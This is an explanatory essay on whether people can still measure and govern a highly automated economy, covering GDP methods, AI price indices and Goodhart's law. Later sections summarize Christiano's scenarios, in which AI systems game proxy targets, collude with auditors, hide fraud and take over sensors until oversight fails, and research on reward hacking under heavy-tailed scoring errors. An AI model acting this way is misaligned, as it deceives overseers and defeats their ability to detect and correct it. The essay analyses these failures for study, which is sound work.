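# Whether people can still measure and govern a highly automated economy

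## What does it mean to measure and govern an economy?

A highly automated economy is one in which AI systems and machines carry out most production, trading and management decisions. No country has one yet. One worry is that people could lose track of what such an economy was doing, or could see what it was doing but find that their usual means of changing it no longer worked. A severe loss could then build up for years while the figures still looked respectable. Others expect the reverse, because machines leave records that people never did. Both sides start from how people measure and govern economies now, which is less mechanical than a headline growth rate suggests.

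Governments were late to measure their economies. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which now compiles the national accounts, the United States had only scattered and sometimes conflicting data on its economy before the 1930s, and the lack of data hampered policy in the Great Depression. The Commerce Department commissioned the economist Simon Kuznets to estimate national income, and his first figures reached the Senate in 1934. A monthly series introduced in 1938 immediately showed that incomes had fallen 11% between August 1937 and March 1938, a drop that annual statistics could not have tracked.

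### How statisticians make the main figures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces for final use, leaving out the goods and services that firms use up in making others. US GDP was $29.3 trillion in 2024. Statisticians estimate it using methods that vary from item to item, which the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025) lists in a long table. For new cars, they multiply the number sold by the average price paid. For most goods sold in shops, they use the Census Bureau's surveys of retailers. For the income of the self-employed, they start from tax returns and correct for income that people don't report. Because the returns arrive late, they estimate the latest two years from indicators such as construction spending. They base early estimates of spending on funerals on counts of deaths. Where no data arrive in time, they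 use their judgement to extend the recent trend, a method listed in the table as "judgmental trend".

GDP includes some output that nobody buys or sells. The Bureau of Economic Analysis treats homeowners as businesses that rent their homes to themselves, and estimates that rent from survey data on rental values. Estimating an unobserved value from observed ones is called imputation. The accounts exclude housework and the care of one's own family by convention, and illegal trade for lack of data.

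For many services, including health care, legal services and child care, the first quarterly estimate relies on payroll data. Statisticians use workers' earnings to estimate what they produced, a shortcut that suits an economy in which people do the work.

To calculate real growth from spending, statisticians divide most components of spending by a price index. If spending rises 5% and prices rise 3%, real output has grown by 1.05/1.03 − 1, or about 1.9%. If the index had wrongly shown prices rising 2%, measured growth would have been about 2.9%. An error in measuring prices therefore causes an opposite error in measuring output. The first estimate appears about a month after the quarter ends, and revisions follow for years. Even so, the early figures reliably show whether growth is positive and whether it is speeding up, according to periodic studies cited by the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

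The data for the price index come largely from people visiting stores. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index*, a handbook chapter last updated in 2023, reports that the Bureau collects about 94,000 prices a month, roughly two-thirds of them that way, plus about 8,000 rents. When a 64-ounce carton of orange juice shrinks to 59 ounces, the collector picks a similar item to replace it, and an analyst decides whether to adjust the new price for the change in what the buyer gets. The index formula cannot use a price of zero, so the Bureau enters a very small price for anything free.

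US unemployment figures come from a monthly survey in which Census Bureau staff contact about 60,000 households by telephone or in person, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* describes. Benefit records would miss the many jobless people who exhaust their benefits or never apply for them. Interviewers ask what people did in a particular week, rather than whether they are unemployed, and a computer program classifies the answers. People count as unemployed if they have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work now. Workers awaiting recall from a layoff also count, whether or not they have looked, but people who have given up looking do not. Nine times in ten, the estimate is within about 300,000 of what a full census would find. Total unemployment ranged from 7 to 15 million over a decade.

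### People as the instruments

Unlike a weather service, which owns its thermometers, a statistical agency depends on people who could refuse to cooperate. An older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics handbook describes households and businesses that supply price data "without compulsion or compensation" to human collectors who use cars and telephones.

The United States federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025 for lack of an approved budget, and most price collection stopped. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the Bureau normally estimates a missing price from the movement of similar items in the same month. It had no similar items for October, so it carried forward September's prices and April's rents, a method that can understate inflation when prices are rising. The Bureau also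 collected no household survey answers for October and announced that it would not collect them later, so that month has no official unemployment rate. It did later obtain most of the October price data that it takes from sources other than its own surveys, and it scheduled employers' payroll figures for release with November's. These data were in stored records that staff could collect after the shutdown, while the household interviews could not be delayed.

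Besides answering surveys, people report on an economy informally as they live and work in it. Customers complain, auditors count the stock, nurses resign from a badly run ward, and accountants occasionally take a file to the regulator. These people can notice things that nobody thought to ask about. Employers get such witnesses whenever they hire workers, even though they hire them for other reasons. If a warehouse replaces two hundred pickers with robots, it also loses two hundred people who might have mentioned that the fire doors were locked, and the robots' logs will include the fire doors only if somebody decided to record them.

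Human witnesses sometimes misremember or keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, and some take part in the fraud themselves. A complete machine log may well be better evidence than a frightened employee's testimony. But logs and witnesses fail in different ways, so a society that replaces witnesses with logs will miss different problems.

### Recorded, understood, steerable, going well

People arguing about the economy often conflate four claims, each of which can be true without the next: that someone records the economy, that people understand it, that they can steer it, and that it is going well.

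In a hypothetical fishing port, the harbour office weighs every catch to the kilogram, and the catch shrinks for five years. Despite the accurate records, nobody knows whether the cause is warmer water, disease or poaching. Then biologists trace the loss to foreign trawlers that take the young fish just outside the port's waters. People now understand the problem but can do nothing about it, because the port has no authority there. A treaty later gives the port control of the whole fishing ground, and when the council lowers the new quota, the boats land less. But with an election coming, the council sets the quota high, and the stock collapses.

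More weighing scales on the quay would not have stopped the trawlers. A treaty signed before the biologists came would have given the council a power it did not know how to use. The four claims also do not strictly depend on one another in sequence. A port with no records might thrive, and people steer many things they do not understand, as most drivers do.

An economy is opaque if people can record its results but cannot work out what caused them or what condition the economy is in. The port was opaque in this sense for its first five years. An economy is governable if people can change its course on purpose, by means that still work when they use them, even if they govern it badly.

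### Observability

In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, a system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs over some stretch of time and any known inputs. The state is the set of quantities that, together with any inputs, determine what the system will do next, and the outputs are what the instruments measure. Rudolf Kalman gave the idea its standard form around 1960.

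Suppose a farm has two quantities of interest, its yearly sales *s* and the salt *z* in the groundwater beneath it. Sales grow 2% a year and the salt grows 10%:

sₜ₊₁ = 1.02 sₜ

zₜ₊₁ = 1.10 zₜ

Suppose a farm's only instrument is its account book, so the only measured output is sales, *s*. The farm waters its crops from a river, so salt in the groundwater never affects sales. The accounts read 100, 102, 104.04 whether the groundwater holds 1 unit of salt or 1,000. The salt is unobservable from the accounts, however careful the bookkeeping or long the record. If a village drinks from that groundwater, somebody has to test a well to find out how much salt is in it.

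Now let the farm pump its water from the ground, so that salt cuts the next year's crop:

sₜ₊₁ = 1.02 sₜ − 0.1 zₜ

If sales rise from 100 to 101 but would have reached 102 without salt, the shortfall is 1, so z = 1/0.1 = 10. Two entries in the account book are enough to calculate z, even though nobody measured it.

The textbook test for observability gives a yes or no answer, but in practice observability is a matter of degree. If the 0.1 were 0.001, the salt would still pass the test, but an error of 1 in the recorded sales for the second year would make the estimate wrong by 1,000. The calculation also requires knowing the 1.02 and the 0.1 and being able to rely on them not to change. They might stay constant on a farm, but in an economy they depend partly on what people expect and what they are trying to get.

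### Proxies, Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

The villagers wanted safe water but had only the farm's account book to go by. Much economic measurement has a milder form of this problem. People want safety, health or a decent living, which they can't measure directly, so they track a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what they want. Reported crimes stand in for safety, and the number of deaths stands in for spending on funerals.

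A proxy can remain useful for a long time if nobody gains by changing it. The number of deaths, for example, can be used to estimate funerals because nobody causes deaths to raise the estimate. But a police chief who can win promotion through a fall in reported crimes has a reason to prevent crimes and also a reason to talk victims out of reporting them, which is usually easier. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people or machines are rewarded for changing it. How much value it loses depends on how the proxy and the goal are related, which theorists have since analyzed formally.

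In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas argued that statistical relationships estimated under one policy can shift when the policy changes, because people adapt to it. This argument is known as the Lucas critique. Suppose decades of data show low unemployment whenever inflation is high. If a central bank raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms may come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, leaving unemployment where it started. The bank's forecast would then be wrong even though the data behind it were accurate. The same argument applies if automated systems, rather than people, adapt to the policy.

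### How far automation has gone

The steadiest official series on AI in American business comes from a Census Bureau survey that runs every two weeks. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses reported using AI, and 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Figures from before November 2025 are not directly comparable because the Census Bureau widened its question that month from AI used in "producing goods or services" to AI used in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

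Even with the wording fixed, the measured rate of AI use depends heavily on whom one counts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms were using AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment. The weighted figure is higher because larger firms are more likely to use AI. In August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using it, according to Census data charted in Poleg's *Data Dashboard*. Surveys of workers give a still higher figure. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work in November 2025.

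All of these measure use, which is a weak guide to automation. A firm where one clerk tidies her emails with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has handed its purchasing to AI agents. These are AI systems that act with delegated authority, for example by buying, trading, writing code or managing other systems.

No economy is highly automated yet, so many claims about one rest on argument and analogy. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) looked for signs of the transition in investment, AI adoption, industrial robots, data-centre electricity and employment projections. They judge that the preconditions for an agentic economy are already visible, but call it "not yet a completed global institutional order" and say that they do not directly measure full delegation to agents. Nobody yet has comparable data worldwide from firms or sectors on which tasks people have delegated,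 how complete the audit logs are and how often humans step in to override. Gondauri and Batiashvili write that researchers would need such firm or sector data to estimate the effects of AI and robots on output, jobs or productivity.

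## What do official statistics miss when AI does the work?

Without full data on which tasks people have handed to AI, statisticians see that work mainly when somebody pays for it. If AI makes a task almost free, they may see very little of it. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm that covers the AI and chip industries, warned in *AI Dark Output* (2026) of a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution in which most of the new output is invisible. The firm uses "dark output" to mean value produced by AI that national accounts, price indices and job figures miss or badly distort.

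Some dark output is work that firms and households used to pay people to do, such as drafting a simple contract. The client still gets a contract, but the lawyer's fee drops out of the figures. The rest is work that nobody did before because it cost too much. If the price of a literature review falls from $2,000 to $2, researchers may run one before every project. SemiAnalysis expects this new work to far exceed the replaced work in the long run. The new work is also harder to detect because nobody loses a wage when it begins.

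Errors of this kind could lead a central bank to keep interest rates too high, because it would overestimate inflation and therefore underestimate growth. In December 2025 Kevin Warsh, since chosen to chair the US Federal Reserve, said that anyone relying on the data would be late to realize that the country could grow faster without inflation.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in the idea that AI could take over tasks, because it sells subscribers a monitor of those tasks. It estimates that tasks costing about $1.5 trillion in labour could be automated or substantially helped by current AI. This headline figure is easy to misread, and the firm describes it as "exposed labor, not missing output". The firm counts a task only if the evidence is at least as strong as a business saying that it already uses the tools. It has not yet found stronger evidence, such as a firm successfully defending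 AI work in court or an insurer taking on the risk. Most of the evidence it has found suggests that AI is helping workers rather than replacing them.

For scale, $1.5 trillion was about 5% of US GDP in 2024. If a tenth of that sum were left out of the figures in a single year, statisticians would understate growth by about half a percentage point. Whether it would be left out depends on who was buying the work.

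### A will and a legal opinion

Suppose a household pays an AI service $5 for a will that would once have cost $1,000 from a lawyer. Final spending on wills falls by $995. The change in real output depends on the price index. If statisticians treat the two wills as the same product, they record a price fall of 99.5%. Dividing $5 by 0.005 gives $1,000 at the old prices, so real output has not changed. If they treat the AI service as an unrelated product, they record $1,000 less legal work and $5 more software, so real output falls by $995.

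The household also has $995 left over. If it spends the money on restaurant meals, total spending returns to where it started. Under the first treatment, real output rises by $995, because the household has both the will and the meals. Under the second, real output does not rise, so the figures omit the growth but show no slump.

The second treatment is a danger. When a price collector's usual item disappears, the collector looks for a similar one, and a collector who visits law firms will probably choose another law firm service rather than a chatbot subscription. According to SemiAnalysis's own figures, the price of a basic will dropped from $400 to $150 over 30 years and could now drop to $0.50. The first drop was about 3% a year, so missing it caused only a small error in any one year. The official price index for legal services, meanwhile, rose 4.6-fold between 1987 and September 2024.

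This kind of accounting can still show productivity gains in services wherever the price index follows a well-defined service and its price falls. SemiAnalysis therefore goes too far in claiming that such gains can't appear.

When a business uses AI to do work it used to buy from another firm, GDP does not automatically fall by the amount it saves. Statisticians treat what one firm buys from another as an intermediate input and subtract it to avoid counting it twice. They add up each firm's value added, which is its sales minus its purchases from other firms. SemiAnalysis departs from these rules when it imagines a firm that replaces a $10,000 personnel service with $10 of AI and concludes that GDP has fallen by $9,990.

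In a simplified example, a manufacturer sells $100,000 of furniture to households and buys a $10,000 legal opinion, and nobody buys anything else. The manufacturer then replaces the opinion with $10 of AI.

| Value added | With the lawyer | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| Law firm | $10,000 | $0 |
| AI company | $0 | $10 |
| Total GDP | $100,000 | $100,000 |

GDP stays the same because households still buy the same furniture. The $9,990 moves from the law firm's income to the manufacturer's profit. If competition forces the manufacturer to pass on the saving, nominal GDP falls by $9,990, but furniture prices also fall, and statisticians measure those fairly well. Real output would again be unchanged.

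Figures for separate industries are more misleading. An analyst looking only at the legal industry would see a loss of $10,000 and might conclude that law was in decline, while the furniture industry would appear to have become more productive at making furniture. SemiAnalysis describes a similar problem in hospitals, where AI may speed up paperwork but appear in the figures mainly as revenue for a software company.

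The same reasoning weakens part of the claim about new work. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a cheap AI briefing on someone the user is about to meet, and says its value does not show up anywhere. But if the briefing helps a salesperson close a deal, GDP includes the sale. The value does go unrecorded when the briefing is for personal use, such as preparing for a first date.

The argument holds better for two kinds of work that are never sold. Governments give away most of their services, so statisticians value them largely by what they cost to provide. If a ministry replaces a $10,000 opinion with $10 of AI, it appears to produce $9,990 less, unless the price index treats the opinions as equivalent. Statisticians also value the software that firms write for themselves by its cost, much of which is programmers' pay. Computing and mathematics account for 37% of the tokens (the small pieces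 of text that AI models process) in a March 2026 index from the AI company Anthropic. SemiAnalysis finds it odd that software investment has nonetheless stayed on its earlier trend. One possible reason is that AI helps the same programmers write more code, which a measure based on their pay would miss.

### Ghost GDP

In a scenario that spread widely in February 2026, GDP instead makes the economy look too healthy. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published an imaginary memo from June 2028 in which AI raises profits while laid-off professionals stop spending. Citrini calls the extra output "ghost GDP". Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* that this output inflates the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy, because machines buy nothing for themselves. Citrini describes the memo as "a scenario,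 not a prediction" in its preface, which is reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

Taken literally, ghost GDP cannot exist because output and income measure the same total, apart from statistical error. When a firm sells something, the money becomes wages, profits, taxes or payments to suppliers, who divide it in the same way. An AI system has no bank account, so people own whatever it earns. This reduces Citrini's argument to a question about who receives the income and whether they spend it.

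Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers spend everything and owners spend half, so together they consume 80. Firms invest the other 20 in buildings and machines. AI then raises output to 110, but wages fall to 40 and profits rise to 70. Consumption falls to 40 + 35 = 75, leaving 35. If firms invest that 35, perhaps in data centres, all output is sold and GDP is 110. If they still invest only 20, they have 15 of unsold goods.

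Statisticians count unsold stock as investment, so GDP would briefly make the economy look healthier than it was. Firms would then cut production and GDP would fall. Similarly, in Citrini's (2026) scenario, high earners live on their savings for two or three quarters, which delays the signs of trouble, but by the second quarter of 2027 real GDP has already shrunk for two quarters in a row. The damage is large because, by Citrini's figures, the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending.

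In a rebuttal published that month, the trading firm Citadel Securities argued that the story works only if labour income collapses completely and owners never spend their profits (described in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). The example above needs much weaker conditions. Owners there spend half their profits, and demand still falls short if investment does not rise. Citadel's more useful point is that investment usually responds, and that lower prices let people buy more with the same income.

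An economy could also avoid a slump and still leave most people no better off. According to Lichtenberg, output per person in Britain grew in the late 18th and early 19th centuries while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named Engels' pause. Even perfectly accurate GDP figures would not have shown this, because GDP is a total, but a separate table of wages and profits would have.

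Dark output and ghost GDP could both occur in the same country. People might get cheap wills and free tutoring that statisticians miss, while their wages fall. According to *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), the Nobel laureate Michael Spence similarly thinks the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics, yet could widen wealth inequality.

### Why AI work has no unit

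Statisticians could avoid many of these problems if they could count AI's output directly, as they count screws. SemiAnalysis points out that horsepower let people compare an engine with a horse, and that mental work has no equivalent unit. AI companies usually charge by the token, but a million tokens might contain a useful contract or nothing of value, and someone has to check the output to find out.

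The choice of unit also affects how fast prices appear to fall. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built several price indices for AI models that handle text and code. A conventional index, which tracks each model's price from month to month, fell only about 7% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, because companies seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Quality improved through new models, which cost about as much as the models they surpassed.

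To account for changes in model capability, Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale estimated from 4,605 test scores. He then estimated how the price of a given level of capability changed, a method known as a hedonic index. By this measure, prices per token fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models.

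To see the effect on measured output, suppose households spend 50% more on such services over a year. Their real purchases have grown by about 61% if prices fell 7%, and by 150% if prices fell 40%. If the buyers are firms, however, the error largely cancels out in GDP, because statisticians would understate both what AI companies produce and the inputs that their customers use up.

Zhu acknowledges that the estimated 40% price fall is fragile. Six of the ten tests that anchor the capability scale worked differently for models released in different years, perhaps because some models had met the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated price fall to about 29% a year, with an interval that includes no fall. A change that barely affects the ranking can still greatly alter a price index, because the index depends on the distances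 between scores. For example, three students with marks of 50, 60 and 90 rank in the same order as three with 50, 60 and 65, but the best student in the first group is much further ahead.

Most buyers care about the price of a finished task, which can move differently from the price of a token. If the price per token halves but a new model uses three times as many tokens to reach an answer, the task costs 50% more. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a task. Depending on the method and the starting month, his central estimates ranged from prices falling by more than a third a year to prices more than doubling, and all were consistent with no change. The main problem was that token use per task had been measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so he had to apply those counts to every earlier month. He has withdrawn the result for tasks that he reported in an earlier version. The quality-adjusted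 price of a token has probably fallen, but these data are not enough to tell whether the quality-adjusted price of a task has.

The index also has narrower limits. It uses list prices without discounts, gives little-used models as much weight as popular ones, and shows no decline between January and July 2026. Other methods show much faster price declines. Zhu reports an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that the lowest cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. This estimate differs from a price index, which has to cover what people buy across the whole market.

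### Free services and unpaid work

A person who plans a holiday with a free chatbot adds nothing directly to GDP. If advertisers pay for the chatbot, their payments are a business cost, like a manufacturer's payment for legal advice. GDP misses the chatbot's value to the user, just as it misses most of the value of clean water, because people would pay far more for water than they actually do. Economists call this difference consumer surplus. GDP was never meant to include it, so a large surplus from free AI would show the limits of GDP rather than a mistake by statisticians.

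Unpaid housework is a larger omission. SemiAnalysis cites an estimate by the UK's Office for National Statistics that household production equaled 63.1% of measured GDP, and one by the economist Duncan Ironmonger that it equaled 78% of the market economy in Australia. In 1934, the economist Margaret Reid proposed treating a household activity as productive if the household could pay somebody else to do it, so cooking dinner counts but eating it doesn't.

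Leaving unpaid housework out of GDP does little harm to growth figures as long as the amount changes slowly, but it distorts them when work moves between paid and unpaid. If a parent takes a job and hires a child minder, both wages enter GDP, even though the parent was already looking after the child for free. AI may shift work from paid to unpaid. When someone stops paying an accountant and does her own tax return with a chatbot, measured output falls even if the return is just as good.

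Statisticians can change what counts as output. In 2013, US statisticians began to count research and development, along with other intellectual property, as investment. SemiAnalysis estimates that this revision added about $3.6 trillion to measured output over the 1990s, but it barely changed the growth rate because the addition was spread over the decade. Counting AI-assisted housework would be harder because nobody has good data on it, which is why SemiAnalysis leaves unpaid work out of its own monitor.

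### Have the gains happened yet?

Official figures may show little productivity gain from AI because most of the gain has not happened yet, which is a simpler explanation than mismeasurement. In February 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026), adapting the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark about computers. Slok found no sign of AI in figures for employment, productivity or inflation, and little evidence of it in the profit margins and expected earnings of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

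If firms across the economy were making savings from AI that official statistics miss, their profits should have risen, or competition should have lowered their prices. The absence of higher profits is better evidence against such savings than the absence of higher productivity, because profits can be measured without a price index. When the manufacturer replaced its lawyer, for example, its profit rose by $9,990. Firms are also unlikely to overlook their own costs.

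Managers' own accounts match the official picture of slow progress. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors, in which executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week and nine in ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis on nearly 490,000 company earnings calls, which also matched the official picture. Executives have a strong incentive to tell investors about savings, so the fact that they report few suggests that savings are limited.

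Productivity gains from AI may take time to appear. According to a May article in Fortune (2026), Federal Reserve researchers concluded that individual employees were working faster but that the workforce as a whole had not necessarily become more efficient. Firms often have to spend money and reorganize before a new technology pays off, so measured productivity can dip before it climbs, a pattern economists call a J-curve. The dip may partly reflect mismeasurement, since some of the early spending builds skills and routines that statisticians do not count as investment.

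Economists had a similar argument when US productivity growth fell after 2004. Smartphones and free online services were spreading at the time, and some people suspected that the figures were missing the benefits. In 2016 David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found little evidence that this explained the slowdown. Statisticians had mismeasured computer equipment, but they had also done so before 2004, when the United States made more of it. Correcting the errors made the slowdown in labour productivity look slightly worse.

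The economist Chad Syverson reached a similar conclusion in 2017. He found that productivity growth had slowed in dozens of countries, and that the slowdown was no larger where people made or used more digital technology. Estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet also fell far short of the roughly $3 trillion in output lost to the slowdown.

These studies cover earlier periods and cannot settle what AI is doing now. They tested whether the errors had grown enough to explain a slowdown, which is a harder test than whether errors existed. The figures might miss AI's effects for new reasons, especially if prices that used to fall by a few percent a year start to fall by 99%. But given these studies, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that the figures are missing a large boom, and so far nobody has met it for AI.

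Job figures are open to dispute too. SemiAnalysis has found that employment is falling and pay is rising in the sectors most exposed to AI, relative to the rest of the economy. It treats this as a possible sign of dark output. But average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If an office employs ten juniors at $50,000 and ten seniors at $150,000, average pay is $100,000. If five juniors leave, it rises to about $117,000. An ordinary hiring freeze would have the same effect, so the pattern is weak evidence that AI did the juniors' work.

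Even the label "exposed to AI" has no agreed meaning. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Slok compared five measures of exposure. Some track what workers do with AI, while others rate what AI could do in theory and give higher results. The five measures differ most for jobs commonly considered at risk, such as telemarketing and tax preparation.

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Within days, the number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). The signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to understand the economics of such powerful AI and build institutions to steer it. The statement does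 not mention GDP, price indices or other official statistics.

The signatories expressed their worries about evidence mostly outside the statement itself. *We Must Act Now* (2026), the organizers' announcement from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, quotes Tom Cunningham, an organizer and researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, as saying, "We are driving in the fog". Another organizer, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson, had spoken of "flying blind" when he launched a dashboard based on private payroll records. Both meant that economists know little about AI's effects, a broader complaint than SemiAnalysis's. Better price indices would help with part of this problem, but they would not show what AI will do next.

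## Can pursuing measurable targets make an economy opaque?

Statisticians may miss a $5 will, even though nobody set out to hide it, because their methods suit an economy in which lawyers write wills. Figures also become unreliable when somebody rewards people or machines for changing them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. AI could make this worse because AI systems can find ways to change a figure that people would never have tried.

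Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described where this could lead in *What failure looks like* (2019). Part I of the essay, on measurable goals, runs roughly as follows:

1. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no such score to go by.
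2. Machine learning widens this gap, because it lets people try far more strategies.
3. People give AI systems proxies to pursue, such as profit in place of value to customers, or fewer complaints in place of good policing.
4. Over time the proxies and the goals come apart. Companies raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces cut complaints by suppressing them.
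5. People notice, improve the proxies and restrict the worst abuses, which works for a while.
6. The economy becomes too complex for people to repair the proxies by thinking about them. They leave the repairs to trial and error as well, which needs a measurable target of its own, perhaps one that covers a longer period.
7. Millions of systems pursuing simple targets end up working against any large reform, and human intentions have little effect on where society goes.

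People can correct a bad proxy as long as they can tell for themselves when it has failed. Once they also judge the repairs by a score, a repair that raises the score without fixing the problem counts as a success.

Christiano adds that appearing prosperous is itself one of the easily measured goals the systems pursue. Real prosperity is one way to appear prosperous, and he expects people to get richer for a time. But if flattering figures become easier to produce than real improvements, the systems will produce the figures, and the signs that would have alarmed people will disappear. He doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

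The farm whose salty groundwater cut its crop shows how pursuing measurable targets could make an economy opaque. Sales came to 101 instead of the expected 102, and anyone with the account book could work out the salt level from the shortfall. Suppose the farmer installs an AI manager and rewards it for steady sales. When the crop falls short by 1, the manager buys vegetables from a neighbour and resells them. Sales reach 102, and the same calculation now gives a salt level of zero. Every entry in the book is true, but sales no longer vary with the salt, so they can't be used to measure it. A farmer who also looked at purchases would notice the problem, unless the manager had a target for those too.

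### A society that checks everything

An obvious remedy is to measure more things and punish cheating. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines a society that does both well. AI systems run factories, warehouses and investment funds. People can no longer tell why one factory design is better than another, so they judge by results. Early on, an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. People then change the rewards so that a system takes a large penalty if its fraud is discovered later, and AI systems learn to avoid anything that people will eventually recognize as fraud. People also audit the auditors and install so many cameras that corrupting one achieves little.

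These measures work, and people become healthier and happier in every way they can measure. Meanwhile, the automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, and chief executives can discuss their own companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points. Machines build and install the sensors. Inspectors who take a factory apart find components they don't understand and have to ask another AI system whether it makes consumer goods or weapons. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people understand. People grow numb to the warnings. Eventually the systems for detecting trouble fail completely, and no report shows it, because machines have taken over the sensors and the data.

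The penalty for discovered fraud is the weak point, because a system can avoid it either by committing no fraud or by committing fraud that nobody discovers. As long as people can uncover almost any fraud, honesty is easier. More sensors help only if people keep thinking of new things to look for, and in the story they think far too slowly to keep up.

Christiano does not present this story as a forecast. He writes that alignment is somewhat harder, society copes more competently and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he guesses the story is around the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. It centres on a world that changes beyond recognition in about three years, and he thinks slower change would make it much less frightening. In the discussion under the 2019 essay, he said that in his median outcome people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

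### When harder selection still helps

Neither account contains any mathematics, and whether a proxy comes apart from its goal depends on how the two are related. Suppose a city scores proposed projects. Let V be a project's true value and X the error in measuring it, so that the score is

U = V + X

Assume that V and X are independent, that both follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero, and that both have the same spread. The expected true value of a project with score u is then

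E[V | U = u] = u/2

A project that scores 20 points above average is, on average, 10 points better, and one that scores 40 points above average is 20 points better. Choosing higher scores therefore always helps on average, but by half as much as the scores imply. A larger error shrinks that fraction, but never to zero. If the error has three times the spread of the value, the fraction is 1/(1 + 3²), or a tenth.

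Searching harder also widens the gap between score and value. If both spreads are 10 points, the top scorer among 100 projects scores about 35 on average and is worth about 18. The top scorer among 10,000 scores about 54 and is worth about 27. The city gains 9 points of real value from the larger search, but the score now overstates the winner's value by about 27 points instead of 18. In this case Goodhart's law makes the score more misleading without making it harmful to pursue.

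The result changes if enormous errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the value grows. Fortunes have heavy tails and human heights have light ones, which is why one billionaire can have more money than everyone else in a football stadium combined, while even the tallest person adds very little to the crowd's total height.

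Suppose the city's scores are exact except for one project in 1,000, whose accounts are faulty. The errors are at least 10 points, and errors ten times as large are a tenth as common. If the city picks the best of 10 projects, probably none will have faulty accounts, and the winner will be about 15 points better than average. If it picks the best of a million, about 1,000 will have faulty accounts, and the largest error will typically be thousands of points. The project with that error will almost certainly win. Since the errors are unrelated to value, the city could have done as well by choosing a project at random.

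In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result. They considered options that score above some threshold, and assumed that the error is independent of the value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected value of those options falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the value has no upper limit, their expected value grows without limit. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for losing the gain from selection. A related post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, makes clear that hard selection does not leave people infinitely worse off under these assumptions.

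AI developers often try to limit the damage from inaccurate scores by keeping a trained system's behaviour close to that of the original system. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help if the scoring errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a system might write 999 ordinary reports in every 1,000 and one that scores a million points too high. Its average score would rise by 1,000 points, though its behaviour would hardly have changed. An inspector who read 100 reports at random would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing odd.

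Developers could cap the score to limit the size of any single error, but a cap discards information when real outcomes are extreme. A share-trading system with a capped reward, for example, receives the same score for every loss beyond the cap, however large.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are programs that score a chatbot's answers during training, to see which case applies to current AI. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for text with extremely high scores found only small gains. This is somewhat reassuring, but the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of the value, an assumption that "seems to be violated in practice". Earlier experiments found that training too hard on such scores eventually made the answers worse, which independent light-tailed errors would not cause.

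Choosing projects by their measured scores can fail when the measurement error depends on a project's true quality, even if the errors average out to zero. Suppose a city measures very good and very bad projects exactly but measures middling ones with a large error. The highest scores will then go mostly to middling projects that got lucky, and searching harder will not turn up the excellent ones. In a real economy this dependence may be worse, because a firm with a bad product has more to gain from faking its results than a firm with a good one.

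### When the proxy leaves something out

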